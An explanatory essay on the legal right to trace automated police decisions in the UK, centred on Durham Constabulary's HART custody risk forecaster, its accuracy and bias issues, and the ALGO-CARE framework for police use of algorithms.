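# Transparency and the right to trace automated decisions in law enforcement

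## What it means to trace an automated police decision

Tracing an automated police decision means reconstructing how it came about, from the data that went in to the action that followed. Police forces use software to forecast who is likely to offend again, match faces, sort cases and draft reports. Much of it relies on machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from past examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. When the output affects what the police do to someone, that person may want to trace the decision, as may a defence lawyer, a judge or the public. No single law grants a right to do this, so lawyers derive one from data protection law, the rules on how public bodies must take decisions, and the guarantee of a fair trial.

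Suppose the police arrest a 24-year-old man for burglary. His local force runs a rehabilitation scheme that lets some suspects avoid court, but only if the force's software forecasts that they are moderate risk. Durham Constabulary developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) for a scheme of this kind. The custody officer, who is responsible for people held at the station, enters the man's details, and the software forecasts high risk. The officer refuses him a place and the case moves towards prosecution. Software like this is an advisory tool, because the officer can decide otherwise. Under UK data protection law, a decision about a person is automated in the strict sense only if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Some legal rights apply only to automated decisions, though the two kinds of decision can look the same to the suspect.

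He might ask the police for any of these:

1. Notice: confirmation that the police used software at all, and for what.
2. A decision record: the stored evidence of this one decision, meaning the inputs, the software version, the settings, the output and what the officer then did.
3. An explanation: an account of why the system gave its result, in terms that he can understand and dispute.
4. Access to the system itself: its source code, the trained model, the data it learned from, or a chance to run test cases through it.
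5. Human review: a fresh look by someone with the authority and the information to change the outcome.

A force can satisfy any one of these and fail on the other four. A line in a custody leaflet gives only notice. A server can hold a flawless decision record for every suspect without any suspect knowing that the server exists. An officer can offer an explanation ("your earlier arrests counted most against you") with nothing on file to check it against. On review, a senior officer might overturn the refusal out of sympathy without knowing what the software did, so the man would get his place but learn nothing about why he was refused.

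*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) distinguishes between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision, which people easily confuse. A police force can publish the general explanation before it arrests anyone, but a person who has been arrested wants a plain explanation of the decision in their own case. This is hard to provide because, according to *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, current technical methods tend to produce explanations that even a legal expert may struggle to follow.

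Kroll and colleagues, cited in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018), found that even experts may be unable to predict what a program will do by reading its code. In written evidence to Parliament in April 2017, Oswald, a legal scholar, and Urwin, Durham Constabulary's head of criminal justice, said that access to source code does not by itself produce a tool that people can understand and challenge. They added that access could help others test the tool for accuracy and bias.

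### Secrecy and complexity

A model is opaque when people cannot tell how it reaches a result, either because someone withholds the rule it uses or because nobody can follow that rule. A court can order a company to disclose a secret formula, but disclosure will not help if the model is too complicated to understand.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examine the reasons organisations give for keeping such systems closed. Two of these are that people would "game" the system if they knew how it worked and that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg think both reasons are weaker than they appear. Disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions all hold: the system relies on loose proxies for what it is trying to measure, the person can change those factors, the change takes little effort or expense, and it improve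 their result without making them more deserving of it. Age and criminal record are among their examples of things a person cannot game. The gaming argument therefore does little to justify secrecy about a custody forecast that relies on past offending. It better justifies secrecy about a tool that looks for suspicious payment patterns, since a fraudster can quickly change those.

The main argument for trade secrecy is that it lets innovators recover their costs. That argument arguably largely fails when a public body builds its own tool or commissions a bespoke one, because the public has already paid for the development. It is stronger for products that a police force buys off the shelf. In practice, ownership can still prevent people from finding out how a decision was made. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions an Australian applicant who could not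 find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the software and intellectual property law protected it.

Models vary in complexity. The simplest is a decision tree, a sequence of questions that ends in a result. The first question might be whether a person was arrested in the past two years, and the second whether he was under 18 at his first arrest. If both answers are yes, the result is high risk. The computer chooses the questions by trying many of them on past cases, keeping the one that best separates people who reoffended from people who did not, and repeating the process within each group. Anyone can follow a small tree, so it is an interpretable model, meaning one simple or structured enough that its own workings serve as the explanation.

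A single tree tends to reflect accidental patterns in the data it learned from. A random forest reduces this problem by growing many trees, each from a different random sample of past cases, and letting them vote. If 290 of 500 trees vote "high" and 210 vote "moderate", the forecast is high. Individual errors tend to cancel out, so a forest usually forecasts better than one tree would. But no single path explains the result, and a lawyer who printed all 290 routes to "high" would still not have the reason. *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals* describes a song recommender that its writers helped to build for KKBOX, an Asian streaming service. The final model was a related type of forest, in which the trees do not vote independently, with more than 1,000 trees, each at least 16 levels deep. Some of its important inputs had been calculated from the raw data, so an accurate explanation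 of why it recommended one song over another would have cited quantities that appeared nowhere in the original records.

A deep network turns its input, such as the pixels of a face, into numbers and sends them through many layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the total and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the final numbers are right on known examples. A technician could store every multiplication and replay the whole calculation, but even this complete record would not contain a reason such as "the jaw matched". Training selects weights because they reduce the error, and in general no single weight represents a reason that a suspect could dispute.

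### Why police use is different

A suspect cannot choose another police force in the way that a customer refused a loan without explanation can try another bank. *Recital 59*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, refers to a "significant degree of power imbalance" when police use AI, and to surveillance, arrest and loss of liberty as possible results. A longer extract, *Recital 59 High-risk AI systems in law enforcement*, adds that a badly trained or poorly tested system may single people out unjustly.

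The police also have better reasons for secrecy than most organisations. Publishing the detailed workings of an investigative tool could teach offenders to avoid it, and Oswald and Urwin accept that such a tool should not be open to everyone. But when a tool helps to decide whether somebody goes to court, they think the person affected or their lawyer should receive information about its use. Cofone and Strandburg point out that disclosure is not all-or-nothing, so a force can show an auditor or a judge what it has good grounds to keep from the public.

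### Older duties: reasons and a fair hearing

People sought reasons for official decisions long before police used software to make them. Four men serving life sentences for murder went to court to learn why the Home Secretary had set their minimum terms at the length he did. Stephen Doody's was 15 years. The case reached the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, as *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993). Counsel for the Home Secretary argued that each man knew the facts of his own crime and could work out the reasons for himself. Lord Mustill, with whom the other judges agreed, rejected this because a prisoner knew the materials before the trial court but not "what the judge and the Home Secretary made of them". The same reasoning would apply if police told a suspect flagged by software that he already knew his own record.

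Lord Mustill gave two grounds for requiring reasons. Refusing them was unfair in itself, given what was at stake for the prisoner, and without them a prisoner had virtually no way to spot an error that would entitle a court to intervene. He also held that someone who may make representations against a decision will often need the gist of the case against him first. However, he said English law recognised no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, and whether one arose depended on the circumstances. The prisoners were entitled to the substance of the judges' advice, but not to the documents themselves. Later in 1993, according to a summary by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA), the court in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Duggan* gave prisoners a right to the gist of the reports and the reasons behind their security category.

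Oswald and Urwin apply Doody directly to software. They argue that if a minister must show how his mind is working, the same is likely to hold for an algorithm doing a similar job, and that commercial confidentiality is unlikely to justify withholding an explanation. A judge could reject this analogy, because Lord Mustill made the requirements of fairness depend on context, and the life prisoners stood to lose years, whereas the man in the cell has lost a chance to avoid prosecution. In an older case, Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment, objectors to a motorway wanted to challenge the government's traffic forecasts. As the blog Administrative Law Matters recounts in *Administrative Law Values IV*, Lord Diplock accepted that they should have enough information to challenge the accuracy of the facts and the validity of the arguments. The Lords nevertheless held that fairness did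 not require the department's witnesses to face cross-examination on the forecasting method.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone facing a criminal charge the right to a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a digest of judgments by the court's registry, explains how this right applies to technical evidence. Prosecutors must as a rule disclose all material evidence for or against the accused, including evidence about the reliability of other evidence. The defence must have an effective way to challenge an expert, and withholding the technical details behind an expert's report can put the defence at an unfair disadvantage. In Yüksel Yalçınkaya v Türkiye (2023), which concerned data from a messaging application, the court found a violation partly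 because the accused could not comment on the full decrypted material about him. Where the defence cannot test such data directly, the national court must examine it even more closely.

Disclosure has limits here too. Courts may weigh the need to keep police methods secret, but they may restrict the defence only as far as strictly necessary and must compensate for this in other ways. In the British case of Rowe and Davis (2000), the prosecution withheld evidence without putting it before the trial judge, and the court found a violation. It found none in Jasper, another British case from that year, relying on the fact that the undisclosed material formed no part of the prosecution's case.

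Jasper makes it harder for the man refused rehabilitation to rely on Article 6, because his trial, if he has one, will be about the burglary, and the jury will probably never hear of the forecast. Article 6 seems to apply more clearly to software whose output becomes evidence, such as a face match, than to software that decides which suspects go to court. Oswald and Urwin still treat his situation as an Article 6 concern.

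### Recording the whole process

Sometimes an answer is missing because the people who built, bought and used a system did not think to record the choices a later investigator would need. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity". Their remedy is reviewability, which means designing the entire process so that it leaves the records a reviewer needs. They borrow the idea from English administrative law, where a court generally asks whether the process was lawful rather than whether the outcome was right. Their definition of automated decision-making includes advisory tools that only inform a human. Their scheme has four stages, which the right-hand column below applies to the custody forecast.

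| Stage | Steps | Possible records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why the force wanted a forecast; the supplier's contract and the force's rights to inspect |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Which past cases the model learned from; which factors the designers kept or dropped; error rates |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The man's inputs and result; what the officer saw and did; what happened next |
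| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who checked the tool and what they found; what the force released, and to whom |

Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what actually happens, because daily practice drifts from the manual. If the manual tells officers to treat the forecast as advice, but the log shows they followed the forecast in every case for a year, the log is better evidence of who is deciding.

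Much of this review does not require understanding the model's calculations. Public bodies must consider relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones, and a judge could use the list of inputs to decide whether a suspect's postcode should have been among them. *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals* reaches a related conclusion from an engineering perspective. It favours event logs, statistical checks and certification because no layperson could follow a model with a thousand decision trees.

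Recording everything would be a mistake, because logs about suspects are themselves sensitive and a mass of unorganized data can make a fact hard to find. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will read them. They propose a framework but do not report testing it, and they concede that transparency achieves little unless somebody has the power to act on what it reveals. The records may not be meant for the person affected, who would still need to be notified and given an explanation separately.

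A judge can go through the named inputs to a custody forecast one by one and strike any improper factor. A face-matching network takes in pixels, so it has no such list of factors. A reviewer can still check who bought the network, what images it was trained on and how often it errs.

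## The Durham custody forecasting tool

In mid-2016, researchers installed HART at Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England. Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist at the University of Cambridge, had built it with the force. Custody officers were to use it when choosing people for Checkpoint, the force's rehabilitation scheme for suspects at moderate risk of offending again. Suspects who completed the scheme avoided prosecution.

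In 2017 the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* described HART as software for deciding whom to keep in custody, and Lawrence Sherman, a Cambridge criminologist involved in the project, suggested in the article that it could also inform bail decisions. Urwin corrected this in evidence to MPs that December. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she said the purpose was to support decisions about rehabilitation. A suspect who had learned about HART from the news could easily have misunderstood its purpose.

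Barnes trained the model on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. For each one the computer had the facts on file when the suspect arrived and a record of the next two years. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, sets out the three classes it learned to forecast:

- High risk: a new serious offence within two years, such as murder, wounding, robbery, or a sexual or firearms offence.
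- Moderate risk: a new offence, but no serious one.
- Low risk: no new offence.

"Offence" here means something closer to "arrest". One man in Urwin's case studies counted as a high-risk outcome because police arrested him for rape, although they took no further action. Another counted because he was charged with arson and wounding, although a court found him not guilty.

The model used 34 predictors. UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending* reports Urwin as saying that 29 of them concerned earlier offending, and the rest included age, gender and postcode. One predictor was the number of intelligence reports the force held on the suspect, regardless of their quality or truth. In 2013, suspects forecast as low risk averaged fewer than two such reports, and those forecast as high risk averaged about 71.

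The force also decided that the worst error was a low forecast for someone who then committed a serious offence. Random forests can be trained to weight some errors more heavily than others. Giving this error more weight produces more false alarms but misses fewer dangerous people. The finished model put 16.7% of the training cases in the high class, although only 11.2% of them led to a serious offence. The weighting shaped every tree but does not appear in any tree's questions, so a suspect who traced his own forecast would not find it.

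### One forecast, step by step

Take the 24-year-old burglary suspect again and give him an invented record. He was 15 at his first offence and has six earlier offences, the latest six months ago and none of them serious. The force holds 12 intelligence reports on him. A toy forest of three trees, also invented, would deal with him like this:

| Tree | First question | Second question | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
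| A | Under 16 at first offence? Yes | More than five earlier offences? Yes | High |
| B | Any earlier serious offence? No | Last offence within a year? Yes | Moderate |
| C | More than ten intelligence reports? Yes | Under 25 now? Yes | High |

The forecast is high by two votes to one. Suppose he discovers that three of the 12 reports are about another man with the same name. With nine reports, his case follows the other branch of tree C, which in this toy example ends in a vote for moderate. The forecast becomes moderate, so he can join Checkpoint. In a forest this small, the trace is also an explanation that he can understand and dispute.

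Even here the intelligence reports have no fixed weight. Trees A and B don't use them, and in tree C they lead to a high vote only because he is under 25. A 40-year-old with the same 12 reports could get a different vote.

HART had 509 trees and about 4.2 million decision points, or roughly 8,250 per tree. Each suspect follows a single path through each tree, so a forecast uses only a tiny fraction of these points. If the trees branched evenly, each path would be about 13 questions long, and the whole forecast would rest on some 6,600 answers. Real trees branch unevenly, so these figures are only rough. With the suspect's 34 inputs and a stored copy of the forest, a technician could print every answer and the resulting votes.

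The printout would still not explain the result, because the same predictor would appear hundreds of times with different cut-offs, pushing towards high risk in one tree and moderate risk in another, depending on the questions before it. Even if he counted the trees that used intelligence reports, he would not know whether three fewer reports would have changed the result. To find out, somebody would have to change the number and run the forest again.

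Durham was more open about its tool than the maker of COMPAS, an American risk tool. Urwin told MPs that the force had named its method, its open-source software library and its predictors. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that the force could publish all 4.2 million decision points, but that understanding them would take a huge amount of time and effort. Urwin said that giving a suspect the decision points "tells them nothing", and suggested that the suspect might care more about what information the model had used.

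Her case studies support that suggestion. One 24-year-old's inputs included one earlier murder offence, a category that covers attempted murder. The entry came from an arrest on suspicion of attempted murder, after which police took no further action. He received a high-risk forecast with 264 votes, and police did not arrest him in the following two years. A list of his inputs would have shown him that entry and given him something definite to dispute, though it would not have shown how much the entry affected the forecast.

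The decision record should also include the vote counts. Another man got 248 votes for high, 242 for moderate and 19 for low. His forecast was high by a margin of six votes, and more than half the trees had voted for a different class. A reviewing officer could not have seen this in a file that contained only the word "high".

A lopsided vote could mislead in the other direction. A 32-year-old former soldier got 454 votes for low risk, and 87 days later police arrested him for rape. He lived outside the force area, and HART used only Durham's records, so it had no access to his caution and conviction elsewhere or to other forces' intelligence about domestic abuse.

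### How often the forecasts were right

Urwin tested the model on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which Barnes had used to build it. She compared each forecast with what the force recorded over the next two years. The model was right 62.8% of the time, against an estimate of 68.5% when Barnes built it. It correctly forecast 52.7% of the people who went on to commit a serious offence, against an estimated 72.6%.

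Some fall in accuracy was likely, because the first estimates came from testing each tree on cases left out of its own sample, and models usually do worse on fresh data. Recorded violent and sexual offences were also rising in Durham. An earlier forest that Barnes had helped to build for an American probation service fell further on the same measure, from 61.4% to 35.0%. Urwin's study used independent data, but she was the force's head of criminal justice and Barnes supervised her thesis. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* nevertheless calls the study independent.

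The BBC reported much higher figures of 98% accuracy for low forecasts and 88% for high forecasts. Urwin's results show where these figures came from. The table gives the outcomes for each forecast, calculated from her figures for 2013.

| Forecast | Serious offence | Other offence | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 33.8% | 54.1% | 12.1% |
| Moderate | 9.6% | 63.8% | 26.6% |
| Low | 2.4% | 19.0% | 78.6% |

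Of the people with a low forecast, 98% did not go on to commit a serious offence. That figure includes the 19% who committed a lesser offence, for whom the low forecast was wrong. Of the people with a high forecast, 88% went on to commit an offence of some kind, but by HART's own definition a high forecast was right only about one time in three.

For a suspect hoping to join Checkpoint, the most important figure is the 54.1% who went on to commit a lesser offence. HART classed that outcome as moderate risk, so an accurate forecast would have made them eligible. They account for about 1,490 custody events in the 2013 data.

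The model's deliberate caution also protected the public less than the 98% figure suggests. Urwin emphasised that the worst error, a low forecast followed by a serious offence, stayed rare at 108 cases. But the model also gave a moderate forecast in about 726 cases that ended in a serious offence, and Checkpoint recruited from the moderate class. Together, these two kinds of error rose from 3.1% of all cases in the original estimate to 5.6% in 2013. Urwin concluded that the model had become more cautious, because forecasts that were too high increased by more percentage points than forecasts that were too low. That is true across all three classes, but it obscures the increase in serious offenders the model missed.

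### Officers against the model

For seven weeks in the autumn of 2016, custody officers made their own forecasts without seeing HART's. They predicted whether police in Durham would arrest each suspect again within two years and whether any new offence would be serious. Urwin compared 888 pairs of forecasts and found that officer and model agreed in 56% of them. HART classed 15.1% of suspects as high risk, while officers classed 6.4% that way. When HART forecast high risk, the officer agreed about one time in ten. Officers chose moderate risk for nearly two-thirds of suspects. Urwin suspected that they were avoiding the high and low classes because a mistake there would be worse.

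Because this exercise measured agreement, it could not show who was right. Barnes later followed up people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported Barnes's preliminary results, in which HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. The gap was wider for low forecasts, where HART was right 78.8% of the time and officers 66.5%. Thompson also reported that HART had identified 89.8% of the people who returned for a serious offence. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 52.7% Urwin found on the same measure, and may correspond to the BBC's 88%.

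*FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, an article by the criminal justice campaign group Fair Trials, compares the 53.8% to flipping a coin. But HART had three classes, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Forecasting moderate for everybody is a tougher comparison, and would have been right 48.4% of the time in 2013. HART beat that by 14 points that year, but its advantage over officers in the later study was under two points.

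Comparisons like these become harder once a tool influences decisions. Oswald and Urwin pointed out in their evidence to Parliament that if one assessor rates a suspect high risk, the other rates him low, and he goes to prison, nobody can learn who was right, because he cannot reoffend in the community while in prison. Checkpoint creates a similar problem. If it works, some people correctly forecast as moderate risk will stop offending, and their forecasts will look wrong.

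Barnes argued that HART's greater value was consistency, because it applied the same rules to everyone while each officer develops his own. An MP asked Urwin whether algorithms should be free to use information that people could not normally consider, such as a parent's criminal history. She said the force could list exactly what went into the algorithm, but nobody could say what was in a custody officer's mind. An officer with 25 years' service might remember arresting the suspect's father, whereas HART did not use parents' criminal records.

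She was right that human judgement is hard to inspect. A technician can rerun a random forest with one fact changed to see whether the forecast changes, but nobody can do that with an officer. A court can, however, ask an officer for his reasons and compare them with the custody record. HART also left the decision to an officer, so a suspect who was refused a place faced both a forecast he could not follow and a human judgement that was hard to inspect. Urwin told MPs that officers sometimes went against the forecast, but she did not have figures for how often.

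### Postcodes and neighbourhood profiles

Two predictors described where the suspect lived. They were the first part of his postcode and a code from Mosaic, a commercial classification of neighbourhoods that Durham bought from Experian, a credit-reference company. Fair Trials lists profiles including "Asian Heritage", "Disconnected Youth" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope". Experian described people in the "Low Income Workers" profile as having few qualifications and watching a lot of television. It also gave profiles typical first names, such as Abdi and Asha for "Crowded Kaleidoscope".

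HART did not use a suspect's own ethnicity, and Urwin noted that 97% of people arrested in Durham were white, so the racial bias reported in American tools might not apply there. That figure does not rule out bias against the other 3%. A neighbourhood label such as Asian Heritage introduces ethnicity indirectly, even for residents it does not describe.

The BBC quoted the developers' defence that a postcode had "no direct impact" on a forecast, because the model combined it with all the other predictors in thousands of ways. A random forest combines every predictor in this way, including earlier murder offences, so the defence does not show that a postcode never changes a result. In a vote of 248 to 242, a different postcode might have changed the forecast. Urwin found a statistically significant link between postcode and forecast, though differences in offending between areas could explain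 some or all of it.

The developers themselves warned, in a 2017 study that Fair Trials quotes, that if police concentrated on areas with high forecasts, they would make more arrests there, and those arrests would feed into the next version of the model. Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* reported that the force was removing some of the postcode information.

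Urwin defended the model's use of gender to MPs. She said men and women offend differently, so without gender the model would overestimate the risk from women and underestimate the risk from men.

### The end of HART

Fair Trials obtained figures showing that Durham had used HART to assess 12,200 people 22,265 times between 2016 and 2021. Fair Trials reports 12,262 moderate forecasts, 7,111 low and 3,292 high, which add up to 400 more than the total number of assessments, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Durham had not released figures on how many of the people it assessed went on to Checkpoint or to prosecution. Fair Trials also said it was unclear whether suspects were ever told that an algorithm had played a part.

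According to Thompson, the force stopped using HART in September 2020, after the research project ended, though Fair Trials gives the year as 2021. Durham said it stopped because of the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal requirements. In 2016, Urwin had pointed out the cost of rebuilding the model when her test showed its accuracy falling as patterns of offending changed. Before the force gave up the tool, HART's developers had drawn on the experience to help write ALGO-CARE, a set of questions for any police force considering similar software.

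## The ALGO-CARE framework for UK police forces

ALGO-CARE takes its name from the eight headings that group its questions: Advisory, Lawful, Granularity, Ownership, Challengeable, Accuracy, Responsible and Explainable. Oswald developed it with Durham Constabulary, and she and Urwin sent a working version to Parliament in April 2017. They published the full academic account in 2018 with Barnes and Jamie Grace, a law lecturer at Sheffield Hallam University.

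Oswald and Urwin thought the AI principles other organisations were publishing gave too little practical help to people running police tools, and they tried to turn public law and human rights into questions those people could answer. Few forces had much experience with such tools. An earlier freedom of information study by Oswald and Grace had found that only 14% of UK forces were using algorithms to analyse intelligence. ALGO-CARE covers any machine-learning tool that may affect people, including tools that classify things or merely assist officers.

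### Whether the tool is fit to use

Under Advisory, a force has to say whether an officer can still decide otherwise, and whether the tool has more influence in practice than on paper. Oswald and Urwin wanted custody officers to be able to override a forecast "both in theory and in practice", and wanted forces to record fully the officers' reasons for doing so. West Yorkshire Police have been developing a tool that forecasts whether a domestic abuse incident will lead to serious harm. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, described its work with the force in its *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2025). The ICO advised that the tool should produce its score only after the officer at the scene had assessed the risk, so that the score could not influence that assessment.

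The "Lawful" element of ALGO-CARE covers the policing purpose, the intrusion into people's privacy and whether the force obtained its data lawfully. The force also has to show how the tool would improve on the force's current practice. The notes include a reminder of the duty to give reasons where a tool informs the outcome of a case.

Granularity concerns the quality of the data and whether the result is detailed enough for its purpose. The notes cite postcode averages, which blur differences between people who live near each other. A force whose tool errs on the side of caution, as HART did, also has to justify that choice.

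Under Accuracy, the force must justify its false positives and false negatives, consider how wrong forecasts affect people, and periodically recheck the tool's stated accuracy. It must also ask whether it understands how out-of-date inputs affect a result. That question would have been useful in the case of the man in Urwin's study whose file still included an attempted murder arrest that had led nowhere.

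### The headings that bear on tracing

**Ownership.** Much of what a defendant can learn about a tool depends on the force's contract with its supplier. If the supplier keeps the source code and the force has no right to disclose it, a judge may order the police to hand over something they do not have. Oswald and Urwin therefore want the initial contract to require the supplier to disclose the tool's workings in a way that lets a third party, such as a defence expert preparing for trial, investigate them "in an adversarial context". They also want the force to obtain rights to use, amend and disclose the tool, and rights over any outside data it uses. Their example is the Mosaic neighbourhood codes in HART. A suspect could hardly dispute his code if the contract stopped the force from revealing how Experian had assigned it.

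These terms mainly protect the force, since the suspect is not a party to the contract and could not normally enforce it. The supplier should provide an expert witness "if required by the force", so a defendant who wanted one would have to persuade the police or a judge to ask.

The **Challengeable** heading contains two questions and offers suspects less help than its name suggests. The first question is how the force will oversee and audit the tool in use, for example to find bias. The second is how the force notifies people when a tool informs "criminal justice disposals", meaning ways of ending a case, such as a caution or a place on Checkpoint. Forces need to notify people only "as appropriate in the context of the tool's operation and purpose". Under the accompanying note, they should consider whether the person or their lawyer needs information.

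Audits cannot replace notification, because an auditor looks at error rates across thousands of people. Those rates could be low even if one man's file contains three intelligence reports about somebody else. He is probably the only person who would spot the mistake, and to do so he needs to know the file exists.

**Responsible.** A force has to consider whether its use of the tool is fair, ethical, in the public interest and transparent, "taking account of the context of its use". Oswald and Urwin added the last condition because they did not think one level of openness could suit every tool. They therefore distinguish investigative tools, whose workings they would not publish, from tools that inform out-of-court disposals.

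Many tools fall between these two cases. Officers may use West Yorkshire's forecasts when deciding whether to seek a protective order against someone, though the forecasts are neither evidence nor a disposal. The ICO and the force agreed that they did not have to give every audience detailed technical information. The ICO still saw a likely benefit in publishing some of the steps the force had taken, including the results of its fairness tests.

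That limit seems sensible, because an offender can hardly game a tool by knowing how often it is right. Yet *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers' validation studies, where they exist, are rarely public.

**Explainable.** The force must have information about the tool's decision rules and "the impact that each factor has on the final score or outcome". The 2017 and 2018 versions compare this to a gravity matrix, a table police use to score how serious an offence is. An offence might start at 3, gain a point if the offender had a weapon and lose one if he played a minor part. Because each factor has a fixed effect, anyone can check the total.

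A random forest has no such column of points, as the toy forest showed. A force could work out a factor's average effect across all its suspects, but the average might be wrong for any one of them. Oswald and Urwin say that a public body should "at the very least" be able to explain the impact of each factor. HART, the tool behind the framework, would have failed this test if it were taken literally.

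HART would have done better on the other question under this heading, since Durham could turn to Barnes. That question is whether the force can call on a data scientist to explain and justify the tool, as it might call a forensic pathologist. Kent and colleagues found that forces often deploy tools where few, if any, staff can tell when a model has stopped working properly, so for most forces the expert would probably come from the supplier. ALGO-CARE has no question about who would pay for the other side's expert.

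### Questions for the police, not rights for suspects

The police force answers every question in ALGO-CARE, and the headings do not give suspects a right to find out about a decision, challenge it or receive an explanation. A force could answer the question under Challengeable by stating that it does not notify anyone. If a force never filled in the form, a suspect could not complain under the framework, which has no regulator, penalty or appeal.

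The questions also do not fully cover the five things that the man refused a place on Checkpoint might want. The force gives whatever notice it thinks appropriate. No question covers keeping a record of the decision in each case. The information under Explainable is about the tool in general, and nothing requires the force to give it to the person affected. Access to the system depends on the contract. The Advisory questions protect the officer's discretion when he makes the decision, but they do not provide for anyone to review the decision afterwards.

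ALGO-CARE could help a claimant in court indirectly. English judges generally expect a public body to follow a policy it has adopted unless it has a good reason not to, so a force that had formally adopted the framework and then ignored it would have to explain why. Policies can also affect whether a tool is lawful. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in Bridges, a facial recognition case, that without specific legislation the police needed local policies governing the technology. A completed ALGO-CARE form might be part of the evidence for such a policy, but the claimant would have to obtain it first. Any duty to give the claimant reasons would come from cases like Doody, and would exist whether or not the force had filled in the form.

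The Council of Europe suggested that law might regulate machine learning better than any combination of non-binding ethical frameworks and self-regulation. Grace (2019), who co-wrote the ALGO-CARE framework, called this "perhaps an astute observation".

### Experimental proportionality

The 2018 article's second proposal concerns tools that nobody has yet proved to work. Under human rights law, police may intrude on someone's privacy only if the intrusion is proportionate to a legitimate aim. A new forecasting tool intrudes on privacy from the first day, but police can only guess at its benefit. If judges demanded proof of the benefit before police used the tool, forces could never gather it, but if judges simply accepted police claims, the proportionality test would be meaningless.

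Oswald and colleagues suggested an "experimental" version of proportionality, which would let police use unproven algorithms under controls and for a limited time. They hoped police could then find out whether data could improve decisions that officers otherwise make inconsistently and on little evidence. West Yorkshire Police planned a similar trial of its domestic abuse tool in one district, Leeds, for six months with extra supervision, and intended to measure the tool's accuracy after 12 months. The force's existing method, a checklist of questions for victims, had performed poorly in several studies, so keeping it also had drawbacks.

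The people in this experiment have not volunteered, and a man wrongly classed as high risk during a trial goes to court just as he would afterwards. A force can reduce the harm by testing on old cases first, as Durham did with its 2013 data, and then by running the tool silently alongside officers before anyone acts on its output. The experiment also needs a definite point at which it can fail, but none of ALGO-CARE's eight headings includes a question about an end date or the results that would make a force stop. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) later addressed this in its *Ethical Decision-Making Guidance for Police Use of Data Analytics* (2021), which told forces to set success criteria and not to roll out a tool that missed them more widely without further work and another trial.

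Oswald and colleagues would keep algorithms out of some decisions altogether, even as advice. They want clarity about which ones, and suggest decisions that may affect the right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, or the fundamentals of a fair trial. In these cases they would not allow experiments or presume that a tool was proportionate. They do not give a full list, and it is hard to tell exactly which decisions they would exclude. Deciding whether to warn someone of a credible threat to their life would seem to be one. West Yorkshire's tool forecasts a class of offences that includes arson endangering life, and officers use it to decide whom to protect. Read strictly, the proposal might rule out this tool, although a better forecast could save lives.

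The 2017 notes said a force should weigh necessity and proportionality to reach a "go/no-go" decision. In the CDEI's reprint of the framework, the same sentence refers to "a decision to implement the tool".

### An invented image classifier

HART at least had 34 named predictors. Suppose instead that a force wants to buy a deep network that identifies vehicles in poor CCTV footage. A camera films a van leaving a burglary at night. The network scores the image 0.71 for a Ford Transit and 0.22 for a Vauxhall Vivaro. Detectives look up Transit owners nearby, find one with an old burglary conviction and arrest him. He wants to know why the network classified the van as a Transit.

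| Heading | What the force could answer | Where the answer runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Detectives choose whom to visit and arrest | They cannot make out the van any better than the network can, so they have little basis for disagreeing |
| Lawful | The purpose is to solve burglaries, and the force obtained the footage lawfully | Nobody knows whether the network beats a human vehicle examiner until somebody compares them |
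| Granularity | The result names a model of van, which narrows the search | The supplier may have trained the network on clear daytime photographs |
| Ownership | The contract gives the force a copy of the network and lets outside experts test it | An expert who opened it would find millions of weights and no stated reasons |
| Challengeable | The force audits results by camera and lighting | An arrest is not a disposal, so the question about notifying people does not apply |
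| Accuracy | The network names the right model in 94% of test images | The 94% does not show whether this image is one of the errors |
| Responsible | An ethics committee approved the purchase, and the force has announced it | This is an investigative tool, whose detailed workings the authors would keep from the public |
| Explainable | The force can supply both scores and call an expert | The inputs are pixels, so there is no list of factors to weigh |

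The force can answer most of these questions honestly and well without answering the man's. One legal reason is that the identification may never become evidence. If detectives use it only to find him, and then find stolen goods in his van, he may never learn of the identification.

The other part is technical, and a better contract would not fix it. A pathologist can point to the features of a wound that indicate a knife. The force's data scientist could tell a court how the supplier trained the network, how often it errs on night-time footage and what score it gives when someone runs the image again. But she could not truthfully say that it recognised the shape of the rear lights unless another method supported this, and such methods have their own problems. The notes recommend considering "the latest methods of interpretable and accountable machine learning", especially for black-box tools,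 but give no advice on what a force should do if those methods are inadequate.

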